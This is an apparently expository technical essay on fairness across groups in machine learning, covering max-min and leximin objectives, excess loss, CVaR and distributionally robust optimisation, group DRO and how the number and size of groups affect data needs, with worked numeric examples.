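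The assumption of equal maximum utilities often fails, since some groups are harder to classify than others. When the maximums differ, Bertsimas and colleagues measure each player's utility as a fraction of that player's maximum, and maximize the lowest fraction instead of the lowest utility. They multiply the guaranteed share, 4n/(n + 1)², by the average maximum divided by the largest, which gives a valid but not always tight bound.

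*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) derives exact bounds on the share of total utility lost to fairness, for any combination of the players' maximum utilities. The loss is largest when one player has a large maximum and all the others have very small ones. For example, suppose two players share a resource that would be worth 100 to one and 1 to the other. Giving each the same fraction of their maximum means splitting the resource in half, so the total is 50.5 instead of 100. The loss is about 50 percent, compared with at most 11 percent for two players with equal maximums.

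In the worst case over all possible maximums, the share of utility that remains shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, whereas the 2011 formula allowed it to shrink as fast as 1/n². *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* also lowers the bound on the utility lost to proportional fairness between two equal players from 8.6 to 6.7 percent. The groups' maximums cannot be extremely unequal when utility is accuracy on yes-or-no questions, because each maximum lies between 50 and 100 percent.

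### Hard groups and excess loss

A max-min objective can greatly increase overall loss for little benefit when one group is hard for every available model. Suppose there are three equally large groups and two models. Model X has losses of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40 on groups 1, 2 and 3, and model Y has losses of 0.38, 0.38 and 0.39. If the developer protects only groups 1 and 2, max-min training selects X. If the developer also protects group 3, it selects Y, because Y's highest loss is 0.39 and X's is 0.40. Overall loss nearly doubles, from 0.20 to 0.38, while group 3's loss falls by only 0.01.

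One remedy is to compare excess losses. A group's excess loss is its loss minus the lowest loss any available model could reach on that group. Here the lowest losses are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.39. Model X has excess losses of 0, 0 and 0.01, and model Y has 0.28, 0.28 and 0. Minimizing the maximum excess loss selects X again.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, develop this idea under the name minimax regret optimisation. The objective is

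min over f of max over g of [L_g(f) − min over h of L_g(h)]

where h ranges over the same models as f. They illustrate the difference with a task of guessing a number, scored by squared error. In one group the number is always 0.1, and in the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The two available guesses are 0.3 and 0.6.

| Guess | Loss, constant group | Loss, random group | Largest loss | Largest excess |
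|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The ordinary max-min objective selects 0.6 because the random group has the larger loss under both guesses. But 0.25 of that loss is noise that no guess could remove. Subtracting each group's lowest attainable loss changes the selected guess to 0.3, which is much better for the constant group and only slightly worse for the random one. Some methods for training language models subtract a reference loss for the same reason.

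Comparing excess losses can also lead to the worse choice. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three models and two groups. The first model has a loss of 0 on group 1 and 1 on group 2, the second has losses of 0.5 and 0.9, and the third has a loss just over 0.5 on group 1 and 0.4 on group 2. Ordinary max-min selects the third model, which they consider arguably right, since it is far better than the second for group 2 and almost as good for group 1. The excess-loss rule selects the second because its largest excess is 0.5, while the third model's is just over 0.5. These excesses arise because the rule compares group 1's loss with the zero loss of the first model, which fails group 2 completely.

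Ignoring unavoidable loss can also hide poor service in practice. If a lender has thin records on recent immigrants, every available model may do badly for them, yet their excess loss could be close to zero. The lender needs better data on them, and changing the objective can't provide it.

The monotonicity result also holds for excess losses. The two halves of a group may have different best models, so the lowest loss on the whole group is at least the weighted average of the lowest losses on its halves. The group's excess therefore never exceeds the larger of the halves' excesses, and splitting the group cannot lower the smallest maximum excess that a model can attain. Using excess loss helps when some groups are just harder than others, but it does not remove real conflicts between groups.

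A developer can also keep ordinary losses and raise the ceiling on every group's loss. In the example with models X and Y, raising it from 0.39 to 0.40 would permit X, which has the lower average loss.

### When extra groups cost nothing

Extra groups do no harm if a single model is best for all of them. In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) give two conditions under which this happens. They assume unlimited data, a model of any form, and a loss that is either cross-entropy or the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of probability forecasts. They prove that each group's loss then has two parts. One is the uncertainty that remains even with the best forecasts for that group. The other measures how far the model's forecasts are from those best forecasts, and only this part depends on the model.

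Take two equally large groups of loan applicants with identical recorded features. In group 1, 70 percent repay, and in group 2, 40 percent do. The model has to give everyone the same forecast, q. The squared-error losses are

group 1: 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²

group 2: 0.24 + (q − 0.4)²

Average training gives a forecast of 0.55, with a loss of 0.2325 for group 1 and 0.2625 for group 2. Max-min training gives a forecast of 0.5 and a loss of 0.25 for both groups. Group 2's loss falls, but the average loss rises from 0.2475 to 0.25, and the forecast no longer gives any information about who will repay.

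The conflict disappears if the label is independent of the group, given the features. Applicants with the same features would then be equally likely to repay in either group, and the same forecast would be best for both. The conflict also disappears if the features reveal the group. The model could then forecast 0.7 for group 1 and 0.4 for group 2, and both groups would have their lowest possible losses, 0.21 and 0.24. If either condition holds for every group on the list, the developer can add any number of groups without having to give up overall performance. The groups may still have unequal losses, since some outcomes are harder to predict.

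Adding groups makes the conditions harder to meet, because each new group may differ in some way that the features do not capture. Both conditions fail in the example with 100 groups. The law can also be an obstacle. Diana and colleagues point out that using protected attributes as inputs is illegal in areas such as credit and insurance.

Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) prove in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?* that minimizing average loss can also produce a max-min fair model. They assume that the available models include a rule that identifies each group from the features. They also assume that a single model can match one model's predictions for a group and another's for everyone else. Deep decision trees and large neural networks can do this. A linear model generally cannot, even if group membership is one of its features, because it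 can shift all of a group's predictions up or down but cannot give the other features different weights for that group.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose average training produced a model that was not the best available for some group. The developer could replace the model's predictions for that group with those of a better model and keep the rest. The combined model would also be available and would have a lower average loss, so the original could not have had the lowest. Average training must therefore give each group its lowest attainable loss, which also satisfies leximin.

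A weaker version of the result covers groups that can be only partly identified from the features. If a rule can identify 80 percent of a group's members without including anyone else, average training does as well on those members as the best model for them. Singh and colleagues handle overlapping groups by forming every combination of attributes. This greatly increases the number of groups, but the increase does not lower performance when data are unlimited and the groups are recoverable.

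Despite these results, a developer who uses the plain max-min rule without breaking ties may select a model that is needlessly bad for the better-off groups.

Experiments by Martinez and colleagues fit the theory fairly well. On the Adult income data, they formed four groups by crossing gender with ethnicity. Training a linear model for average performance gave 84.7 percent accuracy overall and 80.6 percent for the worst group. Max-min training gave 84.5 and 80.6 percent with a linear model, and 84.8 and 80.9 percent with a neural network. These differences are within the variation between repeated runs.

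The results were very different when they predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. They formed eight groups by crossing age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. Max-min training raised worst-group accuracy from 19.0 to 72.6 percent but lowered overall accuracy from 89.5 to 76.2 percent. The difference is more likely due to the groups depending on the outcome the model had to predict than to there being twice as many groups as in the Adult experiment. A model cannot reliably identify such groups from the features unless it can already predict the outcome. Singh and colleagues note that the max-min method of Martinez and colleagues made more than a minor difference only on data sets where the groups depended on the label.

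### Max-min and similar utility

In their survey, Wang and colleagues base the warning about too many groups on the premise that max-min fairness tends to require similar utility across groups. A direct comparison suggests that this description fits equal-error rules much better. Diana and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the COMPAS data, protecting race and sex groups at the same time. Under max-min, the worst group's error rate was about 0.325, and other groups' rates were as low as 0.295. Equalising errors gave every group a rate of 0.38 to 0.39, so all of them were worse off. The researchers also predicted bicycle rentals in Seoul, treating the four seasons as groups. Equalising the errors raised them for autumn and winter without lowering them for spring or summer.

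The survey's explanation is partly right, because max-min training often leaves at least two groups tied for the highest loss. If the developer can move gradually from one model to another, they can usually lower the worst group's loss until some other group's loss has risen to the same level. Diana and colleagues found nearly equal errors for three of the groups in a data set on crime in American communities, while mostly white communities had a slightly lower error.

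When there are exactly two groups and they tie for the highest loss, both have the same loss. Martinez and colleagues note that, with two groups, minimising the gap is equivalent to minimising the worst loss, provided that the developer considers only models that cannot be improved for one group without harming the other. With three or more groups, the two goals can favour different models. The case for requiring similar utility is therefore strongest for two groups, whereas the survey's warning is about large numbers of groups.

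Suppose one model has group losses of 0.40, 0.10 and 0.10, and another has 0.40, 0.35 and 0.35. Plain max-min treats them as equally good because their worst losses are the same. A rule that favors similar losses would select the second model. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst losses, so it selects the first.

Protecting many groups makes leximin more complicated to compute. A limit on the second-highest loss is hard to optimise with because a mixture of two models that meet the limit can violate it. Diana and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the sum of the losses for every pair of groups, then for every set of three, and so on. With 20 groups there are more than a million such sets, but the algorithm does not have to check them all, because for each set size the groups with the highest losses have the largest sum.

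Max-min equalises utility when groups compete for a fixed supply. Bachmat and Livni Navon consider decisions such as allocating specialist appointments to patients or places in a programme for gifted children. A group's utility is the number of successful allocations per member, for example appointments given to patients who have the condition. They assume that there are places for fewer than half the population, that every group could benefit from more, and that the developer can adjust the allocation separately for each group. If one group had a higher utility than the others, the developer could take a few places from it and share them among the rest, which would raise the lowest utility. The max-min solution must therefore give all groups the same utility.

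Max-min can greatly reduce the total number of successes if the developer has much better information about some groups than about others. Suppose there are three groups of 1,000 people and 100 places to allocate. In group 1 the developer can identify people with a 90 percent chance of benefiting, but in groups 2 and 3 the best candidates have only a 10 percent chance. Giving every place to group 1 produces the most successes, 90. If the developer protects groups 1 and 2, max-min gives 10 places to group 1 and 90 to group 2, which produces nine successes in each group and 18 in total. Protecting group 3 as well reduces the total to about 14. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that the price of max-min fairness has no upper limit in settings like this one.

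They also adapt proportional fairness so that each group counts in proportion to its size. Splitting a group at random doesn't change the result of this version, whereas the standard version would in effect count the group twice. With two groups of equal size and accurate risk estimates, the adapted version preserves at least half of the maximum number of successes. In the example, using it to protect groups 1 and 2 would give each group 50 places and produce 50 successes instead of 18.

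Another of Bachmat and Livni Navon's rules gives every group the same fraction of the successes it would have if it received every place. With m groups, the rule achieves at least 1/m of the largest possible total number of successes, so the guarantee falls from a half with two groups to a tenth with ten. They show by example that no better guarantee is possible for this rule.

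## Proofs about protecting groups that nobody has named

The proofs so far assume that the developer has a list of groups. A developer without one can instead protect every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the population, as chi-square DRO does. Lowering α protects more and smaller groups, which can reduce a useful model to random guessing even with unlimited data. In these proofs, the harm depends on the size of the smallest protected group, not on the number of groups.

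### The worst-served fraction

Suppose a developer has 100 examples and sets α to 0.2, so every set of 20 or more examples counts as a group. For any model, the group with the highest average loss consists of the 20 examples with the highest losses, since adding a 21st could not raise the average. The worst-group loss is therefore the average loss over the worst-served 20 percent of examples. This average is called conditional value at risk (CVaR).

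Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, write it as a reweighting of n examples with losses ℓ_i:

CVaR = max over w of (sum of w_i × ℓ_i)

The weights w_i must add up to 1, and none may exceed 1/(αn), so they must cover at least a fraction α of the examples. Chi-square DRO has a looser limit. *DORO*, another 2021 paper by Zhai, Dan and colleagues, proves that for the same α, the chi-square objective is never lower than CVaR.

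Lowering α keeps all the existing groups and adds smaller ones. Ten people form one group at α = 1, 638 at α = 0.5, and 1,023 at α = 0.1, where each individual also counts as a group. As with named groups, the lowest attainable worst-group loss rises or stays the same.

### A hundred identical applicants

Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical records, and 90 of them will repay. Their records are identical, so the model has to give them all the same probability of repaying, q. Cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label, so it is −ln q for each of the 90 repayers and −ln(1 − q) for each of the 10 defaulters.

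If q is above 0.5, the defaulters have the higher loss. For α of 0.1 or more, the worst-served fraction then contains all the defaulters and enough repayers to fill it up, and the CVaR is

[0.1 × (−ln(1 − q)) + (α − 0.1) × (−ln q)] / α

For α of at least 0.2, this is lowest at q = 1 − 0.1/α, the share of repayers in the worst-served fraction. At α = 0.5, that fraction has 10 defaulters and 40 repayers, so the best forecast is 0.8. At α = 0.2, it has 10 of each, so the best forecast is 0.5. The best forecast stays at 0.5 for smaller α, because at any lower forecast the repayers would have the higher loss and become the worst-served group.

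| α | Best q | Worst-group loss | Average loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.362 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.551 | 90% |
| 0.2 or less | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 50% |

The average loss rises steadily as α falls, but accuracy stays at 90 percent until q reaches 0.5. Accuracy then collapses, because the model assigns both labels equal probability and has to choose between them at random. A developer who checked only accuracy would get no warning. Under the objective, q = 0.5 is still better than the original forecast of 0.9, which would give the worst-served 20 applicants an average loss of 1.204.

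### The critical group size

In *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness*, Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this result for cross-entropy and the Brier score. They assume that the developer knows the true probabilities and that the available models include the uniform classifier, which gives every label the same probability regardless of the input. There is then a critical group size:

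α* = (number of labels) × (average probability of the least likely label, given the features)

If α is at or below α*, the uniform classifier is the best model under the max-min objective.

With two labels, each person who has the less likely label for their features can be matched with someone who has the same features and the other label. In this matched set, the features carry no information about the label, so no model can predict the label better than a coin toss. If α is no larger than the matched set's share of the population, the objective protects that set. The uniform classifier has the same loss for every group, so no other model can have a lower worst-group loss. In the loan example, the matched set contains 10 defaulters and 10 repayers, which gives α* = 0.2.

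For two labels, the critical size is also twice the error rate of the most accurate possible classifier. Ordinary models reach about 85 percent accuracy on the Adult income data, which suggests a critical size of about 0.3, roughly where Martinez and colleagues saw the collapse. COMPAS is much harder to predict. If the 64 percent accuracy of Chai and colleagues' plain student model is close to the best possible, the critical size is about 0.7, so even protecting every group that contains half the defendants would require uniform forecasts. This may partly explain why chi-square DRO did so badly on COMPAS.

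With more than two labels, the critical size can be tiny, but forecasts can become nearly useless while α is still far above it. Suppose three labels have probabilities of 80, 19 and 1 percent for everyone. The critical size is 0.03, but at α = 0.39 the best forecast gives the first two labels about 49 percent each.

Martinez and colleagues also prove that the number of groups does not affect the worst-group loss once the minimum group size is fixed. Suppose the population is divided in an unknown way into groups that each contain at least a tenth of it. In the worst case, one group consists of the tenth with the highest losses, and the worst-group loss is the same whether the other people form one group or nine. This is a reason not to take the survey's warning about an excessive number of groups literally, since more groups do harm in this setting only if some of them are smaller.

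### The penalty for not knowing the groups

A developer who protects every large enough group may do worse for the real groups than one who knows which they are. Martinez and colleagues show that this penalty is at most

(lowest attainable CVaR) − (lowest attainable average loss)

where α is the share of the smallest real group. The penalty is the difference in worst-group loss, over the real groups, between the model trained without knowing them and the best model for them. The proof needs only two facts. The first model's loss on any real group cannot exceed its CVaR, and the largest group loss under any model is at least the average loss.

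In the loan example, suppose the smallest real group is a random fifth of the applicants. If the developer knew this, the best forecast would be 0.9, with an expected loss of 0.325 for every group. Without knowing it, the developer would set α to 0.2 and get a coin toss with a loss of 0.693. The penalty is 0.368, which equals the bound. But if the real group were the 10 defaulters and 10 of the repayers, the coin toss would be the best model for that group, and the penalty would be zero.

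Blind Pareto Fairness, the method that Martinez and colleagues propose, gives each example a weight between a small positive number and 1, with an average of α. Each round raises the weights of examples with high losses and then trains the model further. Because no weight reaches zero, the method also optimizes performance for everyone outside the worst-served fraction, which plain CVaR does not. The table gives its percentage accuracy on the Adult data for ethnic groups that were not identified in training.

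| α | White | Black | Asian or Pacific Islander | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 62.3 | 67.5 | 62.0 | 65.5 |
| 0.25 | 65.0 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 68.5 |
| 0.4 | 80.2 | 88.0 | 79.1 | 86.9 |

Protecting smaller unnamed groups made the model less accurate for each of these named groups. At α = 0.15, people with high incomes made up about half of the worst-served group but 24 percent of the data, as the matching argument predicts. Black people made up less than 6 percent of the worst-served group but nearly 10 percent of the data. The method was protecting people whose incomes were hard to predict, who were not mainly members of ethnic minorities.

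### When every individual is a group

At α = 1/n, the worst-served fraction is a single example, so the objective is to minimise the largest loss on any one example. *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, 2016) defends this objective for tasks with rare but important cases. A face detector trained on typical photographs might mistake a watermelon for a face, because it is an ellipse with something like eyes. If such images make up one example in a thousand, a detector can be 99.9 percent accurate and still get all of them wrong. The typical examples rule out most candidate models, so a few rare examples may be enough to choose among the remaining models, if training continues until the model gets those examples right.

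Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler tested this on about 274,000 image crops with a method that concentrates on the examples the network still gets wrong. After 30 passes through the data, the network made no training errors, and its error rate on new images was 0.14 percent. With ordinary training, it still made training errors after 14,000 passes, and its error rate on new images was 0.35 percent. Protecting every individual therefore improved overall accuracy. But they had first discarded every crop that an earlier network misclassified, which guaranteed that some available model could fit all the remaining examples.

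They acknowledge that without this guarantee, a single outlier can make the result meaningless. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical records and all repay, but a clerk records one of them as a defaulter. Minimising the average loss gives each of them a forecast repayment probability of 0.999, while minimising the largest loss gives 0.5. A flexible model could still make good forecasts for applicants with other records, but the objective would not require it to. Leximin is meant to solve this problem with ties.

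### Outliers and wrong labels

Wrong labels, which tend to produce high losses, also matter when α is much larger than 1/n. If a random 20 percent of the labels in a two-label task are wrong, the critical size is at least 0.4, even if the true labels are perfectly predictable.

In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues tested how much outliers matter. They trained networks on 5,049 COMPAS records using average training, CVaR and chi-square DRO. Both robust methods had lower accuracy than average training, overall and for the worst of four race and sex groups, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. The researchers then removed the 200 records with the highest loss under average training, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining records, the robust methods did well and were stable. Randomly flipping 20 percent of the labels brought the problems back, but only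 slightly affected average training.

The label-flipping test is the stronger evidence, because removing the hardest fifth of the data makes any task easier, and some of those records may have correctly described unusual people. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may discard genuine examples.

Their remedy has the same weakness. At each training step, it ignores the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses and applies CVaR or chi-square DRO to the rest. In the loan example with α = 0.2, ignoring 5 percent of examples removes half the defaulters and raises the best repayment forecast from 0.5 to about 0.74. Ignoring 10 percent removes all the defaulters, so the model predicts a zero probability of default. That prediction is right if the defaults were clerical errors but disastrous if they were real, and the developer cannot tell which from the losses alone.

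Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler suggest training on a random sample small enough to contain no outliers, but this requires far more rare examples than outliers. In the setting they use to illustrate their guarantee, the method needs about 4,600 rare examples for each outlier to keep the chance of failure below 3 percent.

*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) extends trimming to models that predict how long patients survive. A patient's loss in such models can depend on the other patients still at risk, so the developer cannot just sort individual losses and discard the highest. The method instead adjusts two sets of weights during training, one to reduce the influence of likely outliers and the other to increase the influence of the worst-served patients among the rest. On two standard data sets, it substantially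 improved results for the worst group while keeping overall performance competitive.

### Why the objective may change nothing

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove a seemingly opposite result. If the loss counts mistakes, a broad family of DRO objectives, including chi-square DRO, selects the same classifier as training on average loss. The exception is when the worst-case loss reaches 1, because all models that reach it have the same objective value.

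Zhai and colleagues give a simpler proof for CVaR. Each loss is either 0 or 1, so the worst-served fraction contains as many of the mistakes as will fit. This means that

CVaR = min(1, error rate / α)

A model with a lower error rate therefore never has a higher CVaR. In the loan example, a model that always predicts repayment has an error rate of 10 percent and a CVaR of 0.2 at α = 0.5. No fixed answer has a lower CVaR at any α, so minimizing CVaR need not reduce accuracy.

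The two results are compatible because the second applies only to models that give a definite answer to every input. At α = 0.15, a developer who allows random answers would again prefer the coin toss, because its CVaR is 0.5, compared with 0.67 for always predicting repayment. Probability forecasts allow the same kind of hedging.

Choosing randomly among models can also help the worst-served fraction without lowering average accuracy. Zhai and colleagues describe five models that are each 90 percent accurate and never wrong about the same example. Each model has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.1. Choosing one of the five at random for each prediction lowers this to 0.2, because nobody faces more than a one-in-five chance of a mistake. Randomizing can't help the identical applicants without lowering average accuracy, because every model that predicts repayment is wrong about the same 10 people.

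Hu and colleagues show that, for the smooth losses developers use in training, DRO is equivalent to minimizing the average of a loss that grows faster on badly misclassified examples. This makes the model more sensitive to outliers without necessarily making its classifications more robust. In each of 12 comparisons using linear models, reweighting individual examples raised the error rate, by 0.1 to 10.5 percentage points.

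*Contextures* (2025) adds that DRO may do no better than training on the average loss because the two produce such similar models. It recommends strong regularisation, stopping training early or using a different loss.

### Restricting what the objective protects

A simple way to avoid the collapse is to give the average loss some weight. Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups*, minimise

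(1 − ε) × CVaR + ε × (average loss)

Here ε is the weight on the average, not the trimmed fraction. In the loan example at α = 0.2, the best forecast becomes 0.5 + 0.4ε, so even a tiny ε makes repayment the more likely label and restores 90 percent accuracy. At α = 0.1, the forecast stays at 0.5 until ε exceeds 5/9. In the experiments by Papadaki and colleagues, the choice of ε similarly mattered a great deal when α was small and hardly at all when it was large.

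Hu and colleagues attribute DRO's poor results to its freedom to reweight each example separately. They propose dividing the data into categories and reweighting only whole categories. On the Adult data, with the two income classes as categories, average training had an error rate of 15.3 percent overall and 30.4 percent under the worst permitted change in the class proportions. Reweighting individual examples left the worst-case error rate at 30.4 percent. Reweighting the classes lowered it to 19.1 percent but raised the overall error rate to 18.7 percent. Reweighting categories gave a lower worst-case error rate than average training in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

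Developers can also restrict groups without listing them. Li, Namkoong and Xia, in *Evaluating model performance under worst-case subpopulations*, measure a model's performance on the worst subpopulation of a given size, with subpopulations defined only by chosen "core attributes", such as age or income. This rules out groups selected for having the wrong label. If the attributes are all in the applicants' records, the 100 identical applicants cannot be divided by outcome, and a forecast of 0.9 remains the best. Developers can also give some groups less weight. Khani and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, prove that no method can reliably estimate the largest gap between a group's loss and the population's if all possible groups have equal weight, but that reliable estimates are possible under some other weightings.

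Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness under Latent Heterogeneity*, learn a limited number of groups during training. One network uses attributes such as race and sex to estimate how strongly each person belongs to each group, and each group has its own predictor that uses only the other features. The training loss combines the average loss with the worst group's loss, and the researchers found that a weight of only 5 to 10 percent on the worst group worked well. On three real data sets, the method improved worst-group performance while keeping overall accuracy competitive. However, it may miss a badly served group that the chosen attributes do not distinguish.

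## How finite data makes each extra group costly

Developers often get more groups by dividing the same people more finely, which leaves fewer examples in each group. Test scores then become noisier, so the worst group can look worse off than it is. Training losses also predict losses on new people less accurately, so the model can actually perform worse for some groups. More data would help with both problems, and theorists have worked out roughly how much more each extra group requires.

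### Shrinking groups

Crossing ten yes-or-no attributes makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups. If the data set has 10,000 examples, the average group has fewer than ten. Each added yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, and many attributes have more than two values. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, give a European example in which three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities make 2,592 groups, even without age.

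Ten people are too few to measure a model's accuracy on a group precisely. If the model is right about eight of them, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 13 percentage points. Himmelreich and colleagues therefore propose judging a model by a range for each group, the score plus or minus 1.64 standard errors. The model passes their optimistic test if the upper end of every group's range is at least the required accuracy. It passes their pessimistic test only if the lower end of every group's range is above the required accuracy.

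Suppose the required accuracy is 70 percent. If the model gets eight out of ten cases right, the range runs from 59 percent to just over 100, so the model passes the optimistic test and fails the pessimistic one. If it gets 800 out of 1,000 right, the range is 78 to 82 percent and it passes both. A developer who uses the pessimistic test therefore has a reason to collect more data on small groups.

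Some fairness measures give small groups less weight. One, by Kearns and colleagues, multiplies the gap between a group's score and the overall score by the group's share of the population. This makes the measure easier to estimate, but Himmelreich and colleagues object that it lowers the standard for minorities. If the largest permitted value is 0.01, a group with less than 1 percent of the population has no protection, because the gap cannot exceed 1. The average group among the 1,024 is below that threshold, with about 0.1 percent of the population.

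The weighting can also discourage data collection. Suppose a model is 85 percent accurate overall and 15 percent accurate for a group that makes up 1 percent of the data. The weighted gap is 0.007, so the model passes. If the developer collects more data on the group and its share rises to 2 percent, the weighted gap becomes 0.014 and the same model fails.

### The lowest of many noisy scores

Measured worst-group accuracy tends to fall as the number of groups rises, even if the model is equally accurate for every group. If its true accuracy is 80 percent for each group, it will score below 80 percent on some groups in the test by chance, and the more groups there are, the lower the lowest score is likely to be. The table gives the expected lowest score.

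| Number of groups | 50 test examples per group | 500 test examples per group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74% | 78% |
| 100 | 65% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 74% |

Dividing a fixed test set into more groups makes the effect stronger because each group has fewer examples. With the same predictions on 5,000 test examples, the expected lowest score is about 79 percent for four equal groups and 65 percent for 100.

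Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, make a similar calculation for their image collection, which has up to 400 groups per data set. If m groups have scores with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ, they put the expected lowest score at

μ − σ × √(2 ln m)

This is an approximation for large numbers of groups with normally distributed scores, and it overstates the drop. With 50 test examples per group, it gives 71 percent instead of 74 for four groups, and 63 percent instead of 65 for 100 groups. Mussard and colleagues add that real groups differ in difficulty, so a longer list is also more likely to include one that is truly hard.

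The lowest group score from a single test can reflect both chance and a real difference in how well the model serves that group. New test data can help separate them. A group that scored low only by chance has an expected score of 80 percent on a fresh sample, while a group that the model really serves worse will keep scoring low.

Noise can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model when comparing models by their worst-group scores. With many small groups, the model that scores highest may just have been the luckiest. Mussard and colleagues suggest averaging the few lowest group scores instead, since that average depends less on one unlucky group.

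### Group DRO step by step

Training has a similar problem with noisy losses. The group DRO algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a group at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size and the loss is the network's loss on that example.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
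4. Adjust the network to reduce its loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose four groups start with weights of 0.25. Three have a loss of 0.2 and the fourth has a loss of 1.2. With η = 0.5, which is large but keeps the numbers simple, the fourth group's weight is 0.35 after one update for each group. If the losses stayed the same, the weight would be 0.98 after ten updates for each group. In practice, training reduces the fourth group's loss as its weight grows, until another group's loss is about as high.

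An earlier version of the algorithm trained on whichever group had the highest loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. The later version changes the group weights gradually, which avoids sudden switches between groups. It takes less than 5 percent longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data.

Once a network fits its training data perfectly, every loss is close to zero, so step 2 multiplies each weight by about 1 and step 4 hardly changes the network.

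The results vary more than this explanation suggests. Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO did not improve worst-group accuracy for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, but their figures differ by data set. Worst-group accuracy did not improve on CelebA, and it rose only from 65.7 to 66.4 percent on MultiNLI, a data set of sentence pairs. On Waterbirds it rose from 60.0 to 76.9 percent, although the networks trained with and without group DRO both classified every training photograph correctly. Networks that fit the same examples perfectly can still differ on new ones, and group DRO may have affected which network the training reached before the losses vanished.

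Stopping training early preserves the differences between groups. With early stopping on MultiNLI, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.7 percent, compared with 66.0 percent for training on average loss. Its overall accuracy was lower, at 81.4 percent compared with 82.8 percent.

### Correcting for group size

Even when the network does not fit the training data perfectly, small groups have less reliable training losses. With a strong penalty on large network weights, accuracy on the smallest group in Waterbirds was 15.4 percentage points lower on new photographs than in training. For the largest group, the difference was 1.0 point. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a correction to each group's training loss:

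L_g(f) + C / √n_g

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g, and C is a constant that the developer chooses by trying several values. With C = 2, the correction is 0.27 for a group of 56 examples and 0.03 for a group of 3,500. The small group then counts as the worst-off group even if its training loss is somewhat lower than the large group's.

This correction raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6 to 90.5 percent but lowered overall accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 percent. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. Too large a correction can improve performance on small groups while worsening it on large ones, as happened on Waterbirds with C = 4.

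The correction can make training focus more on small groups, but it doesn't give the model more data about them. If all 1,024 groups had about ten examples each, the correction would add the same number to every group's loss and have no effect on training.

Abernethy and colleagues prove a bound that shows how quickly the problem can grow. For any model, a group's loss on new examples differs from its training loss by at most roughly

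√(D × ln(K × n_min / δ) / n_min)

where K is the number of groups, n_min is the size of the smallest, D measures how flexible the class of models is, and δ is the permitted probability that the bound fails. Dividing 10,000 examples into four equal groups gives 2,500 each, and dividing them into 1,024 gives fewer than ten. The product K × n_min is 10,000 in both cases, so the logarithm stays the same. The bound still becomes 16 times as large, entirely because the groups are smaller.

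### Learning from k groups

A developer who can collect new data may be able to protect many groups much more cheaply. Theorists study this under the name multi-distribution learning, and they express the number of examples required in terms of three quantities:

- k is the number of groups, each of which has its own distribution of examples.
- d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the available models are. It is the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible combination of "yes" and "no". For linear classifiers with 999 features, d is 1,000.
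- ε is the permitted error: the trained model's worst-group loss may exceed the lowest attainable worst-group loss by at most ε.

Learning one group takes about d/ε² examples, so learning k groups separately takes about dk/ε². If the learner can choose which group each new example comes from, about (d + k)/ε² examples in total are enough. The table compares these two totals for d = 1,000 and ε = 0.05. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so the ratios matter more than the exact numbers.

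| Number of groups | Learning each group alone | Choosing which group to sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400,000 | 400,400 |
| 100 | 40 million | 440,000 |
| 1,024 | 410 million | 810,000 |
| 1,048,576 | 419 billion | 420 million |

Learning 100 groups together takes about 10 percent more data than learning one. The groups share the d/ε² examples needed to find a good model, and each group adds about 1/ε² examples, or 400, to check how well the model works for it. But those 400 examples per group add up if the developer defines groups by combining attributes. Twenty yes-or-no attributes would produce the number of groups in the last row.

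In *Collaborative PAC Learning*, Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2017) studied the easier case where all the groups follow the same underlying rule. They found that k groups need only about ln k times as much data as one group if each may have its own classifier, and about (ln k)² times as much if they must share a classifier. In *On-Demand Sampling*, Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022) extended the approach to groups that no model fits perfectly. They proved that when the model is chosen from a finite list, each extra group adds to the data needed instead of multiplying it.

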